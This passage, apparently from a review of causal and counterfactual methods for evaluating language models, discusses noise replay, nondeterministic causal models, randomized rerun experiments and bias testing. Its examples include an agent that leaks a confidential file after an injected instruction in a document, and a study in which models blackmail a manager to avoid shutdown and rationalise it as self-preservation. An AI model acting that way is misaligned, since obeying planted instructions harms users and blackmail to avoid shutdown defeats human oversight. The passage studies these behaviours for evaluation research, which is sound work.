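| 2 | 69.0% | 15.68% | 16.43% | 2.25% | 3.00% | −0.75 |
| 3 | 69.5% | 16.23% | 16.23% | 3.00% | 3.00% | 0 |

Ranked by wins alone, model 3 is first and model 1 last under independent sampling, while model 1 is first and model 2 last under coupling. Corvelo Benz and colleagues conclude that a model's apparent advantage in existing evaluations may be "confounded by the randomness" of generation rather than genuine.

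The last column suggests a different explanation. The difference between wins and losses is the same under both methods, because p(1 − q) − q(1 − p) = p − q, and it ranks the models by average success. The ranking by win rate changes only because win rate counts ties as losses and coupling changes the number of ties. Counting each tie as half a win would give the same ranking under either method.

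Coupling does not always correct a misleading win rate either. Suppose model X always gives the better response to one of two prompts and never to the other, while models Y and Z each give it 60% of the time on both. X has the lowest average success, 50% against 60%. With coupling, X wins 20% of its comparisons and Y and Z each win 15%, so X comes first. With independent sampling, X wins 20% and Y and Z each win 27%, so X correctly comes last.

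Wins minus losses doesn't depend on how the noise is paired when responses have two levels of quality, but it can when they have three or more, so the argument doesn't fully settle what happened in the Llama experiment. Reporting wins, ties and losses separately would show how much of the change came from ties.

### When the same token means something else

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, object that replaying the noise favours the original token even when its meaning has changed. They imagine an agent in a text game that meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. The counterfactual replaces the bear with a lion, and option 2 is now to confront the animal. Because the agent picked "2" before, the replay makes "2" more likely, so a cautious choice with the bear raises the predicted chance of a reckless one with the lion.

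Their method carries over the meaning of an action instead of its wording. It first classifies the observed action, for example as cautious or brave. It then works out how likely each class would be in the new situation, given the class observed in the original one, and selects an action that fits. An expert can define the classes, or another language model can propose them. The method needs only samples from the model, so it also works with hosted models whose probabilities are unavailable. Its main drawback is that it needs many samples.

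In one test, the researchers altered GPT2-XL to turn biographies of men into biographies of women, then used both methods to work out how 250 biographies would have read. The person's most likely profession changed in 40% of cases with token-level replay and in 4% with the new method. In another test, they changed a word in the prompts for Reddit comments. The main emotion of GPT2-XL's continuation changed in 32% of cases with token-level replay and in 2% with the new method.

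These figures show that the method works as its designers intended, but not that its counterfactuals are more accurate. The researchers chose profession as the property to preserve, then measured how well each method preserved it. If changing the gender makes the model write about nurses instead of surgeons, a method that holds profession constant will hide that effect, while token-level replay can reveal it.

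The bear example is a stronger argument, because a prediction shouldn't depend on how the options are numbered. The objection applies mainly when the input changes. It doesn't affect coupled generation when two models answer the same multiple-choice question, because option B means the same thing to both. It does apply when an evaluator wants to know whether an agent would still have attacked a system after a clearer instruction. The agent may phrase its plan differently from the first sentence on, and reusing the saved noise then preserves the randomness in individual word choices rather than a tendency to attack.

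## Causal models that treat sampling as chance

*Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) treats each sampled token as a matter of chance. It drops the assumption behind replaying a run with saved noise, which is that the noise would have been the same if the prompt had been different.

The difference is clearest when a model picks something at random. Suppose a user asks for a number from 1 to 1,000, every number is equally likely, and the model answers 417. Suppose also that adding "please" to the request would leave all the probabilities unchanged. Counterfactual stability implies that the model would certainly still have answered 417 if the user had added "please", because no other number would have become relatively more likely. On Beckers's account, the chance of 417 would have been one in a thousand, as it is for any new request.

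### The simple semantics

A nondeterministic causal model consists of variables, a graph without loops that shows which variables directly affect which, and a probability for each value of a variable given the values of its direct causes, or parents. It needs no noise terms, because a variable's parents determine only the probabilities of its values.

For an LLM, the variables are the prompt, each generated token and the finished output. A token's parents are all the tokens before it, including those in the prompt, and its probabilities are the ones the model computes. To answer a counterfactual question, Beckers changes the prompt and goes through the other variables in order:

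- If all of a variable's parents have the same values as in the actual run, the variable keeps its actual value.
- If any parent has a different value, the variable gets a fresh draw from its ordinary probabilities.

This follows the philosopher David Lewis's view that a counterfactual is about the possible worlds most similar to the actual one, since it keeps whatever the change doesn't affect. *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* (2023), which develops a different theory, also suggests that Beckers's counterfactuals are close to Lewis's.

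Applied to an LLM, these rules give what Beckers calls the simple semantics. If prompt x produced output y, the probability that a different prompt x* would have produced y* is

P(y* given x*).

The actual output y doesn't appear in the formula, so an evaluator can estimate how likely each output would have been under another prompt by running that prompt repeatedly. This is practical when there are few possible outputs, such as the options in a multiple-choice question. It also works with any hosted model, since it requires no access to the sampler.

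The proof, which is Theorem 2 in the paper, has three steps:

1. A different prompt differs from the original in at least one token.
2. Every generated token has the whole prompt among its parents. Even if the new output begins with the same words as the old one, each of its tokens therefore has a parent with a new value.
3. The rules call for a fresh draw at every step. Multiplying the probabilities of these draws gives the ordinary probability of the output under the new prompt.

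For changes of prompt, Pearl's three levels of causal question therefore have the same numerical answer. Beckers stresses that they still differ in meaning, because an observation is about what happened and a counterfactual is about what might have happened.

The same rules apply to a change partway through a text. The tokens before the change stay the same, and the model resamples all the later ones. In the story about Captain Lyra, her name changed to Maeve and Llama 3 wrote the rest with new noise. That version is therefore a valid counterfactual, and so is every other version the model might have written.

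The theorem depends on each token having all the earlier text among its parents. Beckers points out that it fails for Markov decision processes, a standard model of step-by-step decisions in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action. An agent's tools can behave like this. Suppose a search engine ranks pages partly at random, and the agent would have sent it the same query under either prompt. If the search engine's state is also the same, Beckers's rules keep the ranking as it was. Rerunning the agent would produce a new ranking, so an evaluator who follows the rules strictly would have to reuse the recorded response whenever the agent repeats a request under the same conditions.

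### Identical behaviour, opposite counterfactuals

Beckers uses a small example to show what goes wrong when a causal model contains unspecified hidden noise. An LLM receives a prompt of 0 or 1 and answers 0 or 1. Suppose it answers 1 in 20% of runs with prompt 1 and in 30% of runs with prompt 0. In a deterministic causal model, the noise in a run determines how that run would respond to either prompt, so there are four possible types of run. The table shows two ways to divide runs among these types.

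| Type of run | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the prompt | 20% | 0% |
| Reverses the prompt | 30% | 10% |
| Always answers 0 | 50% | 70% |
| Always answers 1 | 0% | 20% |

Both models produce the observed rates of 20% and 30%, so no number of ordinary runs could tell them apart. Now suppose that the prompt was 1 and the answer was 1. In model A, this must have been a copying run, so prompt 0 would certainly have produced a 0. In model B, the run must have been one that always answers 1, so prompt 0 would certainly not have produced a 0. The counterfactual probability is 1 in one model and 0 in the other. (Model A is possible only because the two rates add up to no more than 100%.)

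Chatzi and colleagues accept that the observed rates don't determine the counterfactual, so they specify the sampler. Beckers leaves the sampler out, and the simple semantics gives a probability of 0.7 because prompt 0 produces a 0 in 70% of runs.

### Ignorance or chance

The dispute is older than language models. Pearl treats the probabilities in a causal model as reflecting ignorance of details that determine the outcome. *Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2024) gives the example of a patient who was not treated and did not recover. A deterministic model must contain a fact about whether treatment would have cured her, even if nobody could ever discover it. The statistician Philip Dawid has long objected that in many cases no such fact exists, and that counterfactuals are meaningless in those cases.

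*Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) proposes a compromise. There may be no fact about what would have happened to this patient with treatment, but if the treatment cures 60% of patients exactly like her, she would have had a 60% chance of being cured. This assumes that a person's outcomes with and without treatment are independent, so knowing one doesn't help predict the other. Beckers finds the same assumption in several earlier works, including a suggestion by Dawid himself.

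Galhotra and Halpern (2024) arrived at it separately in *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*. They consider it appropriate if the model includes every factor that affects the outcome and all of these factors are observable. It is not appropriate if a hidden factor, such as a patient's general health, affects the outcome both with and without the treatment.

An example that Beckers takes from Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil makes independence seem natural. A player of Russian roulette must spin and fire either a six-chambered or a seven-chambered gun, each loaded with one bullet. Suppose the player picks the six-chambered gun and dies. If the outcomes are independent, the other gun would have killed the player with probability 1/7, or 14%, because it would have been a different spin. Counterfactual stability instead gives (1/7) / (1/6), or 86%, which treats the player's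 bad luck with the first gun as largely carrying over to the second.

Beckers also argues that in many systems no realistic hidden variable could make the outcome certain. That argument doesn't apply to LLMs, because their samplers use actual random numbers that determine each token. For LLMs, his case depends on whether those numbers belong in a description of the model.

### Three readings of an LLM

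Beckers distinguishes a literal, an idealised and a Gumbel-based reading.

On the literal reading, the causal model includes the pseudo-random generator and its seed. Beckers imagines an LLM that uses the time and date as its seed and is run on a Tuesday. If we ask what the output would have been with a different prompt, the literal reading gives one answer, and an entirely different one if we add "and if it had been Wednesday". He concludes that such answers are useful only for that exact implementation.

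The idealised reading treats each token as a truly random draw from the probabilities the model computes, and ignores how the software makes the draw. This leads to the simple semantics. Beckers believes it matches what people mean by an LLM, and notes that computer scientists usually define the meaning of programs with random steps this way.

The Gumbel-based reading, like the literal one, includes the sampler in the causal model. But its supporters replace the sampler with a more convenient one and assume that they are still studying the same LLM, which makes sense only if the sampler isn't part of the LLM. Beckers says that neither group behind the method gives a theoretical justification for this. That is slightly unfair to Ravfogel and colleagues, who appeal to established models of human choice, but they describe this mostly as an appeal to precedent, and a precedent from psychology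 is weak evidence about how software draws tokens.

He also objects that the Gumbel equation assumes more than stability. In an example from Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, a run produced outcome B, and the new prompt makes B impossible:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| New prompt | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| Counterfactual after B, Gumbel | 35% | 0% | 65% |
| Counterfactual after B, simple semantics | 40% | 0% | 60% |

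Stability allows both A and C, but the Gumbel model shifts five points from A to C. This happens because B won the original draw, so A and C can't have had very high noise values. Without those extreme values, C wins more often because its probability rose by a larger factor. Beckers sees the shift as a side effect of the mathematics that nothing in the observation supports. Someone who believes the noise is real would say that B's win is evidence about the noise and that the shift follows from that evidence.

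### When similar outputs are useful

Beckers still sees a use for replay. He thinks it answers the narrower question of what the output might have been if the prompt had been different and the output had stayed close to the original.

Closeness is useful when researchers want to compare models with fewer runs, as in coupled generation, or when a writer wants to change only a few words of a text. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses Gumbel noise to rewrite students' work so that it fits a marking rubric but still resembles the original. In a test on one set of student texts, a rival method stayed closer to the originals but matched the rubric least well of all the methods, so closeness alone isn't enough even for this task.

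The same bias makes outputs harder to explain. A common way to explain an output is to look for a small change to the input that would have produced a very different output. Suppose a model refuses a request in 60% of runs, and in 30% once a developer removes a suspicious word. After a refusal, the simple semantics gives a 70% chance that the model would have complied without the word. Assuming stability gives only 50%, because every run that refuses the milder request would then also refuse the original, and these runs make up half of the refusals. A developer who relies on the simple semantics might therefore overlook the word that mattered.

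Beckers shows how to add a bias of either kind without hidden noise. A "selection function" lists the outcomes to allow, and the evaluator rescales their ordinary probabilities to sum to 1. To favour closeness, the function excludes the outcomes that counterfactual stability rules out. For explanations, he suggests allowing only outcomes that differ greatly from the original outcome relative to how much the prompt changed, and that are at least as likely under the new prompt as the original outcome was under the old one. He has not yet tested this idea.

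### Would the agent have leaked the file anyway?

The choice between these theories matters when asking what caused a particular act. Suppose an agent summarises a document that contains an injected instruction to send a confidential file to a stranger. Over many runs, it leaks the file 30% of the time with the instruction and 10% of the time without it, perhaps because it sometimes attaches the wrong file. In one run with the instruction, the agent leaked the file. How likely is it that the agent would not have leaked the file in that run without the instruction?

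If each run has a fixed response to both versions of the document, the answer is

1 − (share of runs that leak either way) / 0.3.

The two rates don't reveal that share. It could be anything from zero to 10%:

| Assumption | Leaks only with the instruction | Leaks only without | Leaks either way | Never leaks | Would not have leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual stability | 20% | 0% | 10% | 70% | 0.67 |
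| Independence (Beckers) | 27% | 7% | 3% | 63% | 0.90 |
| No overlap | 30% | 10% | 0% | 60% | 1 |

If we assume stability, the instruction can turn a safe run into a leak but not the reverse, so every run that leaks without it also leaks with it. Those runs make up a third of the leaks, so the answer is 0.67. If we assume independence, the leak that happened is irrelevant, and the answer is 0.9, the probability that a run without the instruction is safe. Without any assumption about the sampler, we know only that the answer lies between 0.67 and 1.

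In all three cases, the average effect of the instruction is 20 percentage points. An evaluator can measure that effect and the two rates it is calculated from by repeating runs, but can't tell from them which row of the table is correct. If an evaluator ran the agent 100 times without the instruction and saw ten leaks, the 95% interval for Beckers's answer would be 82% to 95%. A million runs would narrow that interval almost to a point but would not narrow the range from 0.67 to 1.

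How much the choice matters depends on how often the agent leaks without the instruction:

| Leak rate with | Leak rate without | Stability | Simple semantics | No assumption | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1% | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 to 1 | 29 points |
| 30% | 10% | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.67 to 1 | 20 points |
| 30% | 30% | 0 | 0.70 | 0 to 1 | 0 points |

If the agent hardly ever leaks without the instruction, everyone can blame the instruction for a leak. The last row is a problem for Beckers because the simple semantics gives a 70% chance that the agent would not have leaked without the instruction, even though the instruction has no effect on the leak rate. Changing one irrelevant comma would also give 70%, but if nothing is changed, the leak would certainly have happened under his rules. The 70% is a sensible answer to what might have happened, because a new draw could have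 gone differently, but it does not measure the instruction's share of the blame.

Beckers's answer stays at 0.90, rather than falling to 0.67, when stability is added through a selection function. Removing the instruction makes a safe run relatively more likely, so the function allows a run that leaked with the instruction to either leak or be safe without it. In the opposite direction, the function implies that a run that leaked without the instruction would certainly have leaked with it. No single division of runs into types fits both answers, because the first implies that 3% of runs leak with or without the instruction and the second implies 10%. Beckers can reply that runs don't have types, but then his framework captures only which outcomes are possible under stability, not the probabilities that stability implies in a deterministic model.

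The 0.90 figure is also correct only if both rates apply to this exact situation. Suppose half the agent's documents are short and half are long. It never leaks with short ones, and with long ones it leaks 60% of the time with the instruction and 20% without. The overall rates are still 30% and 10%. But because the agent leaked in this run, the document must have been long, so the simple semantics gives 80% instead of 90%. Document length is the kind of hidden factor that Galhotra and Halpern warn about. Evaluators can fix this problem by repeating the test on the same document, though more runs would not settle the choice between theories.

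Even a certain answer wouldn't always identify the cause. If two documents each contained an instruction that was enough to make the agent leak, removing just one wouldn't prevent the leak, but it would be odd to conclude that neither caused it. In *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) therefore treats this kind of dependence as only one part of a definition of what caused an event.

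### Saved noise and closed models

The best argument for hidden noise is that an LLM's random draws can be repeated exactly, unlike the spin of a revolver. The sampler is a pseudo-random program, so an operator who has saved everything needed for an exact replay can delete the instruction, replay the run and get a yes-or-no answer about whether the file leaks in that run.

The operator could also replay many recorded leaks without the instruction. If 30 of 300 replays still leaked, 90% of the leaks would have depended on the instruction. If 100 still leaked, the figure would be 67%. Unlike fresh runs, this experiment can distinguish the rows of the table, but the result holds only for the sampler in use.

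Beckers objects that the result then describes the random numbers and not the LLM. His example about Tuesday and Wednesday illustrates this dependence, but supporters of replay can accept it. They mean to hold the seed fixed, and changing the day as well would ask a different question. The objection is stronger when someone wants to generalise, because a single replay shows what the LLM would have produced with one set of random numbers, and the next user's run will almost certainly have others.

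Most users of closed models can't try a replay, because they can't see the noise and may not know how the sampler works. The simple semantics still gives them an answer. A defender of hidden noise can reply that the noise exists whether or not users can see it, and that they should give the whole range from 0.67 to 1 as their answer. Beckers considers most of that range artificial, since it comes from models with dependencies that have "no meaningful basis in reality". This objection is more convincing for the patient than for a program, whose developers could look up how its output depends on the seed.

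The two sides' figures may be closer together for real agents. Stability gives 0.67 only if a single draw decides whether the agent leaks. In practice, a leak follows thousands of sampled tokens, and stability applies to each token separately. As with coupled generation, saved noise has much the same effect as new noise once the two texts have diverged. The share of leaks that depend on the instruction would probably be closer to 0.90, even for someone who replays every run with its original random numbers.

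## Experiments that change one input and rerun

The theories in the last two sections differ on what caused a particular leak, but under all of them the injected instruction raised the leak rate from 10% to 30%. An evaluator who knows nothing about the sampler can still measure this average effect by running the agent many times with the instruction and many times without it.

### Two arms in random order

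Researchers call each version of the input an arm of the experiment. A good two-arm design has these steps:

1. Write down the exact change, such as deleting one sentence from a document, and the outcome to count.
2. Keep everything else the same, including the model version, sampling settings, harness, tools and scorer. Use a fresh seed for each run and restore the environment before it.
3. Put the runs from both arms in one list, shuffle it and work through it in that order. Anything that changes over time, such as server load, then affects both arms about equally.
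4. Where possible, hide from the scorer which arm a run came from. An LLM judge that can read the instruction may score the same action differently.
5. Compare how often the outcome occurred in each arm.

If the outcome has probability p in one arm and q in the other, the number of runs each arm needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / (p − q)².

As before, the two constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

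| Rates in the two arms | Runs per arm |
|---|---|
| 30% and 10% | 59 |
| 30% and 20% | about 290 |
| 30% and 25% | about 1,250 |
| 3% and 1% | about 765 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many runs, so an experiment that easily detects a large effect may have too few runs to detect a small one.

Shuffling also allows a simple significance test called a permutation test. If the instruction makes no difference, the labels "with" and "without" are arbitrary, so the evaluator can reassign them at random thousands of times and count how often the relabelled arms differ by at least as much as the real ones.

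The numbers in the table apply to a single document. To estimate the effect on a class of documents, an evaluator needs to run both versions of many documents and should analyse the difference on each one, as in a paired comparison of two models.

### Comparing whole distributions

Many outcomes have more than two possible values. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, recommend comparing the full distributions of responses. One of their measures, the total variation distance, is

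½ × (sum of |p − q| over all outcomes),

where p and q are an outcome's probabilities under the two conditions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. With only two outcomes, it equals the difference in rates.

In one experiment, researchers asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for the best music album ever, 50 times per condition. In some conditions, they first sent a message about the user or the user's opinions. The table shows some results at a temperature of 0.8.

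| First message | Runs that named *The Dark Side of the Moon* | Distance from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 90% | 0 |
| The user is a woman | 100% | 0.10 |
| The album is overrated | 74% | 0.16 |
| The user is American | 36% | 0.54 |
| The user doesn't like the album | 0% | 0.90 |

The last two changes are far too large to be chance, but smaller ones are harder to interpret. Garcia-Lorite and Merino classify the leading album as reinforced or weakened if its share changes by more than three runs in 50. Even if a message had no effect, chance would produce a change that large about a quarter of the time with a baseline of 90%, and more than a third of the time with a baseline of 82%, which they observed at the highest temperature.

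Noise also inflates the distance, because a distance can't be negative. Two sets of 50 runs from the same 82/18 distribution will be about 0.06 apart on average. A permutation test accounts for this, since the distance between the relabelled arms has the same bias.

Observing rare responses takes more runs than observing common ones. At the highest temperature, when the user disliked the album, the model named seven different albums in 50 runs and eleven in 300, and the extra ones were all rare. Garcia-Lorite and Merino conclude that no single number of runs suits every study.

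The rule for sorting responses into categories can matter as much as the number of runs. In a second experiment, the model had to classify a borrower whose debt payments were 40% of income, which was "medium risk" under the rules in the prompt. With one wording of the question, some responses began with "High risk" and then changed to "medium risk". These responses are wrong if only the first classification counts, but the model was right every time if the whole response counts.

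The placement of the user's opinion also changed the results. At the highest temperature, the model still named the disliked album in 4% of runs when the opinion came in a separate message before the question. When the opinion and the question were in the same message, it never named the album in 300 runs. The two placements are therefore different treatments, even though both tell the model that the user dislikes the album.

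### One edit, several changes

The same problem affects counterfactual prompting, in which researchers edit one attribute in a prompt and check whether the answer changes. For example, they have looked for bias by changing a patient's sex in a medical question. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that such an edit is a compound treatment, because it changes the wording as well as the patient's sex, and models often respond to changes of wording that don't affect the meaning.

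One experiment used 919 diagnosis questions for which the patient's sex was irrelevant. Swapping the gendered words changed a small DeepSeek reasoning model's answer on 14.9% of the questions. Paraphrasing one sentence, which changed about as many words, changed the answer on 14.1%. The difference was not significant (p = 0.27). For a larger model, the figures were 7.4% and 6.0%, a small but significant difference (p = 0.04).

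Yang and colleagues therefore propose comparing every targeted edit with a neutral edit of the same size. For each prompt, they calculate what share of the tokens the targeted edit changes, then have another model write a paraphrase that changes a similar share. The sizes need to match because larger paraphrases change more answers. On one medical question, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the share of changed tokens rose from 5% to 60%.

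They then applied this baseline to four existing tests:

| Test | Models | Effect of the targeted edits | Comparison with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedPerturb: medical advice | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | Earlier study reported sensitivity to gender and writing style | 5 of 120 tests significant, all for "colourful" language on the 8B model |
| Q-Pain: pain treatment | GPT-2 Large | 5 of 28 comparisons between groups significant | 4 of the 5 had a significant paraphrase effect too |
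| DiscrimEval: decisions about people | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | Large average differences by race, gender and age | None of 14 differences significant |
| Bias-in-Bios: guessing a profession | Qwen3 8B and 32B | Changing a biography to a woman's made "professor" less likely | Still highly significant |

The method can detect strong effects. When the question was whether the patient was male, swapping the gendered words changed the 8B model's answer 87% of the time, 84 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. Adding a year to the patient's age had almost no effect on the answer, as expected.

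The paraphrases matched the size of the gender edits well but the size of the writing-style edits poorly. The colourful versions often rewrote most of the text, and the paraphrasing model couldn't always change as much without changing the meaning. Because some paraphrases were smaller than the edits they were supposed to match, the one positive result on MedPerturb may be slightly exaggerated. If other paraphrases accidentally changed the meaning, the comparison was too strict, and the negative results may understate the effects of the targeted edits. MedPerturb also has only 100 patient descriptions, so the study could have missed modest effects.

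More importantly, most of these tests compare the size of the changes and ignore their direction. Suppose changing a patient's sex from male to female raises the chance of a referral by five percentage points in every case, while paraphrasing raises it by five points in half the cases and lowers it by five in the rest. A test of size would not distinguish the two edits, even though only the first shows that the model refers women more often than otherwise identical men.

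This matters most for DiscrimEval. Describing a person as Black instead of white raised the 70B model's log-odds of a "yes" decision by 1.00 on average, enough to raise a probability from 50% to 73%. Yang and colleagues compared only the size of the changes on this test, so their result doesn't rule out a consistent preference.

The experiment on Bias-in-Bios also tested the direction of the effect. Changing the subject of a biography to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" against "nurse" by about 0.5. The models usually gave one answer such a high probability that this shift rarely changed it. For Qwen3-32B, the edit changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. The bias was real but had little practical effect on this task, though it could matter more on a task where the model is less certain.

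### Neutral edits and plain reruns

A model can give different answers to the same prompt. If it gives one answer 92% of the time and another answer otherwise, two runs will disagree about 15% of the time. An evaluator can therefore compare a targeted edit with plain reruns to see whether the edit changes the distribution of answers at all. Comparing it with neutral edits of the same size shows whether it changes the distribution more than those edits do.

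Yang and colleagues used both reruns and paraphrases as baselines on MedPerturb. For the rerun baseline, they sampled ten answers to each original prompt and ten to each edited one, at a temperature of 0.7, and compared the two sets with a permutation test. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed a larger difference than reruns alone would produce. But in 12 of those 14, the edit did not have a significantly larger effect than paraphrasing. The researchers caution that the two tests used different measures, which may explain some of the gap between their results.

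The rerun baseline also depends on how consistent the model is. On one question, swapping gender changed the two Llama models' answers by almost the same amount, but only the 70B model's change was significant, because its answers varied less between reruns.

With enough runs, nearly any edit to the input will produce a statistically significant difference from plain reruns, because nearly any change of wording shifts the output probabilities a little. Such a difference is therefore weak evidence that the attribute the edit was meant to change matters. Reusing the same random draws for both versions, as in coupled generation, reduces the noise between runs but does not solve this problem.

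### Resampling a chain of reasoning

Researchers can also make a change partway through a run. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that reading a single chain isn't enough to conclude that the reasons in it caused the decision, since the chain is one sample from the many the model could have written.

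In one experiment, Qwen3-8B read a CV and decided whether to interview the candidate. When the model wrote "Therefore, the answer is no", it then rejected the candidate 99% of the time. But the sentence had almost no effect on the decision, because the earlier reasoning had already made a rejection nearly certain.

To measure a sentence's effect, the researchers have the model continue the chain of thought many times from just before the sentence and many times from just after it. If the model rejects the candidate in 98% of the continuations from before the sentence and 99% of those from after it, the sentence adds one percentage point to the rejection rate.

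Their main experiment used a fictional company in which an AI system learns that a manager is having an affair and plans to shut it down. They collected 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail from each of four models, and generated 100 continuations for every sentence. To find out what happened without a sentence, they used only the continuations in which the model replaced it with one that had a different meaning. *Thought Anchors* (2025), an earlier paper from the same line of work, had shown that for some kinds of sentence, such as expressions of uncertainty, the replacement usually serves the same purpose as the original, so comparing the two shows little about what would happen without it.

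Even when the replacement is different, the original idea may come back later in the chain. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed away, and called the number of attempts its resilience. They then compared the outcomes with and without the idea using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

sum of p × log(p / q) over all outcomes,

which is zero when the two distributions are the same.

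Statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one to four attempts to remove them. Removing them hardly changed the outcomes, with a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003. With only two outcomes, each near 50% probability, this would be a change of at most about four percentage points. Removing sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. The researchers conclude that the statements about survival were mostly rationalisations.

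The result for planning may partly reflect the method. A model that is never allowed to write down a plan for blackmail is unlikely to carry one out, whatever its reasons. The result for self-preservation is also limited, because the threat of shutdown stayed in the prompt throughout. To learn whether the threat contributes to blackmail, an evaluator would have to compare runs with and without it in the prompt. Macar and colleagues call this result a null finding and say it isn't definitive evidence about self-preservation in current models.

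They also tested whether adding a sentence, such as an expression of doubt, could prevent blackmail. Sentences written by hand or copied from other chains had little effect on the blackmail rate. Sentences that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail. The model's next tokens depend only on the text so far, so the difference must come from the wording of the sentences and how well they fit the context. "Adding doubt" is therefore another treatment with several versions, and researchers who test only handwritten ones may wrongly conclude that written reasoning has no influence.

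In another experiment, the researchers studied hints that influence an answer without appearing in the reasoning. They gave a DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a remark that a professor favoured one of the wrong answers. On 40 questions, the hint raised the rate of that answer by at least ten percentage points. For each of these, the researchers chose one reasoning chain in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, supplied the first part of the chain and had the model finish it 100 times.

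The model gave the hinted answer more often when it was given more of the chain. The rate usually rose gradually rather than jumping at one sentence, which suggests that the hint biased many small steps. But with almost any chain, the final answer becomes more likely as the chain goes on. Isolating the hint's effect would require the same measurements for chains that reached the wrong answer without a hint. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint, which is more direct evidence that the hint biased the reasoning.

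Resampling takes a lot of compute. Generating 100 continuations from each sentence in a 50-sentence chain requires 5,000 partial runs. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) raises this objection and adds that resampling isn't "local", because it replaces the chain instead of explaining the one the model wrote. Its method estimates how parts of a given chain affected later parts of the same chain. This is closer to identifying what caused one observed act, while resampling measures an average effect from a given point onwards.

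### Logged data and unshown responses

Companies' records of millions of ordinary conversations are cheaper to use than new experiments, but nobody assigned the conditions in them at random. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a router, a program that sends harder queries to a larger model. The larger model may then appear worse because its queries were harder. The table illustrates this with invented numbers.

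| | Success on easy queries | Success on hard queries | Share of hard queries | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | 90% | 60% | 80% | 66% |
| Smaller model | 80% | 40% | 20% | 72% |

The larger model is better on both kinds of query but has the lower overall score. Query difficulty is a confounder, meaning it affects both which model gets the query and whether the answer succeeds. More records would make the estimate of the misleading six-point gap more precise without correcting it.

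If the log records difficulty, an analyst can compare the models separately on easy and hard queries. If the records are more complicated, the analyst can use double machine learning, which involves predicting both the choice of model and the outcome from the recorded context, then looking for a relationship between the errors in the two predictions. Both approaches fail if the router used information that the log doesn't contain or that the analyst can't recover. Frauen and colleagues consider it an open question whether the prompt and recorded context are usually enough.

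Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, avoid this assumption by using the randomness of generation. Suppose a company wants to know whether factual answers make users continue a conversation. Users with homework questions get more factual answers, but they may also continue more often whatever the answer contains. To separate the effect of the answer from that of the question, the company can generate two responses to each query, show one at random and record both. If only one of the two is factual, the conversation is a randomized experiment with one user, because chance decided whether that user saw the factual response.

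In an invented example, 80% of responses to homework questions are factual, and 70% of the users who ask them continue the conversation. For questions about relationships, the figures are 20% and 30%. In both groups, whether a response is factual has no effect on whether the user continues. If both kinds of question are equally common, 62% of users who saw a factual response continue, compared with 38% of the others, a spurious gap of 24 percentage points. Among conversations where exactly one of the two responses was factual, both rates are 50% and the gap disappears.

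The method requires the choice between the two responses to be random, with known probabilities, but the company doesn't need to record or even know the confounder. If the company saved only the response it showed, an analyst may still be able to send the saved query and context to the same version of the model, generate more responses and estimate how likely a factual one was. Athey and colleagues note that LLM providers keep many old versions available for a while, which makes this practical.

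The estimate is for factual responses as the model actually writes them. If these are also longer, the estimate includes the effect of length. A company that plans to make its current model more factual needs this estimate, but the estimate doesn't show the effect of facts alone.

### Errors that more runs do not remove

A larger sample reduces random error, but several other errors remain the same size however many runs an evaluator makes.

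**Model updates.** Suppose a provider's update raises an agent's leak rate from 10% to 30% while an evaluator is testing a harmless edit. If the evaluator runs all the unedited trials before the update and all the edited ones after it, the edit will appear to raise the leak rate by 20 percentage points. If the trials run in random order and half of each group falls on each side of the update, both groups will average 20%. But if the edit affects the old and new versions differently, the experiment will measure only the average effect. Garcia-Lorite and Merino suggest keeping the response distributions from earlier tests and repeating the same prompts later to detect changes in the model.

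Other users' requests can alter a model's output through batching, and heavy traffic can make an agent's tools time out. Randomizing the order of runs spreads these disturbances across both arms, but it doesn't prevent interference, where runs in one arm affect runs in the other. If a new prompt makes agents use twice as much computing power, it may slow the server for everyone and cause time-outs in both arms. The arms would then have similar failure rates, and the experiment would miss the increase in failures that the company would see after adopting the prompt everywhere. Running the arms on separate but identical servers would reveal it.

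**Biased scoring.** If an LLM judge favours long answers and an edit makes answers longer, the edit will seem to improve them. Judging more examples makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias, as Frauen and colleagues observe. A sample of human ratings can correct the bias if the human raters don't share the judge's preference.

Suppose an evaluator wants to estimate the effect of injected instructions in general, and the effect varies between wordings with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. Testing a single wording with a thousand runs per arm would give a standard error of about ten points, nearly all of it due to the choice of wording. Testing ten randomly chosen wordings with a hundred runs each per arm would reduce the standard error to under four points with the same total number of runs.

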